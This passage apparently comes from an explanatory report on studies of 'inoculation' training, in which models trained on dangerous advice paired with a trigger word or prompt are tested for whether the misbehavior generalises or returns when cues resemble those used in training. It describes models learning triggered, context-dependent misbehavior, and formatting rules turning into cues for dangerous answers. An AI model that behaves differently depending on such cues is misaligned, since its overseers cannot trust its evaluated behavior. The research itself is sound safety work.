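| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

With the ordinary word "quarantine", the model gave dangerous advice about as often as the model that had never read the documents. None of these prompts had produced dangerous advice before the training on it. The model had therefore learned the behavior and connected it to a range of similar contexts. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies that raise the same concern about ordinary inoculation prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found that misbehavior returns when the prompt resembles the one used in training. Riché and Warncke warned that a model may simply learn to behave differently whenever its prompt differs from the training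 prompt.

Versions in which the documents described a harmless mode, such as one where the AI relates everything to baking, also support that warning. Models that read these documents misbehaved less than the baseline, by 9 points on dangerous advice and 13 on other misbehavior, although the word had no connection with harm. Documents about harmful behavior reduced misbehavior more, so meaning still contributed, but some of the benefit seems to come from any clear difference between training and test.

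The new word didn't outperform ordinary inoculation prompting either. Models trained with an instruction that asked for harmful advice gave dangerous advice less often at test than models trained with the new word, and misbehaved in other ways about as much. The method with the new word was also hard to tune. It didn't work consistently for a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results for a 550-billion-parameter one. With six times as many documents, the 120-billion-parameter model gave dangerous advice in 38% of answers instead of 26%.

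O'Brien and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for dangerous ones. With documents that covered several kinds of misbehavior, every run produced almost no dangerous answers when the new word was absent, while ordinary inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. In a second version, the researchers added formatting rules to each question, such as a ban on exclamation marks, and gave part of the reward for obeying them. The model learned to follow the rules with or without the new word. But when the test questions also included formatting rules, dangerous answers became more common again. The rules had appeared alongside the new word in every training example, so they had also become a cue for dangerous answers.
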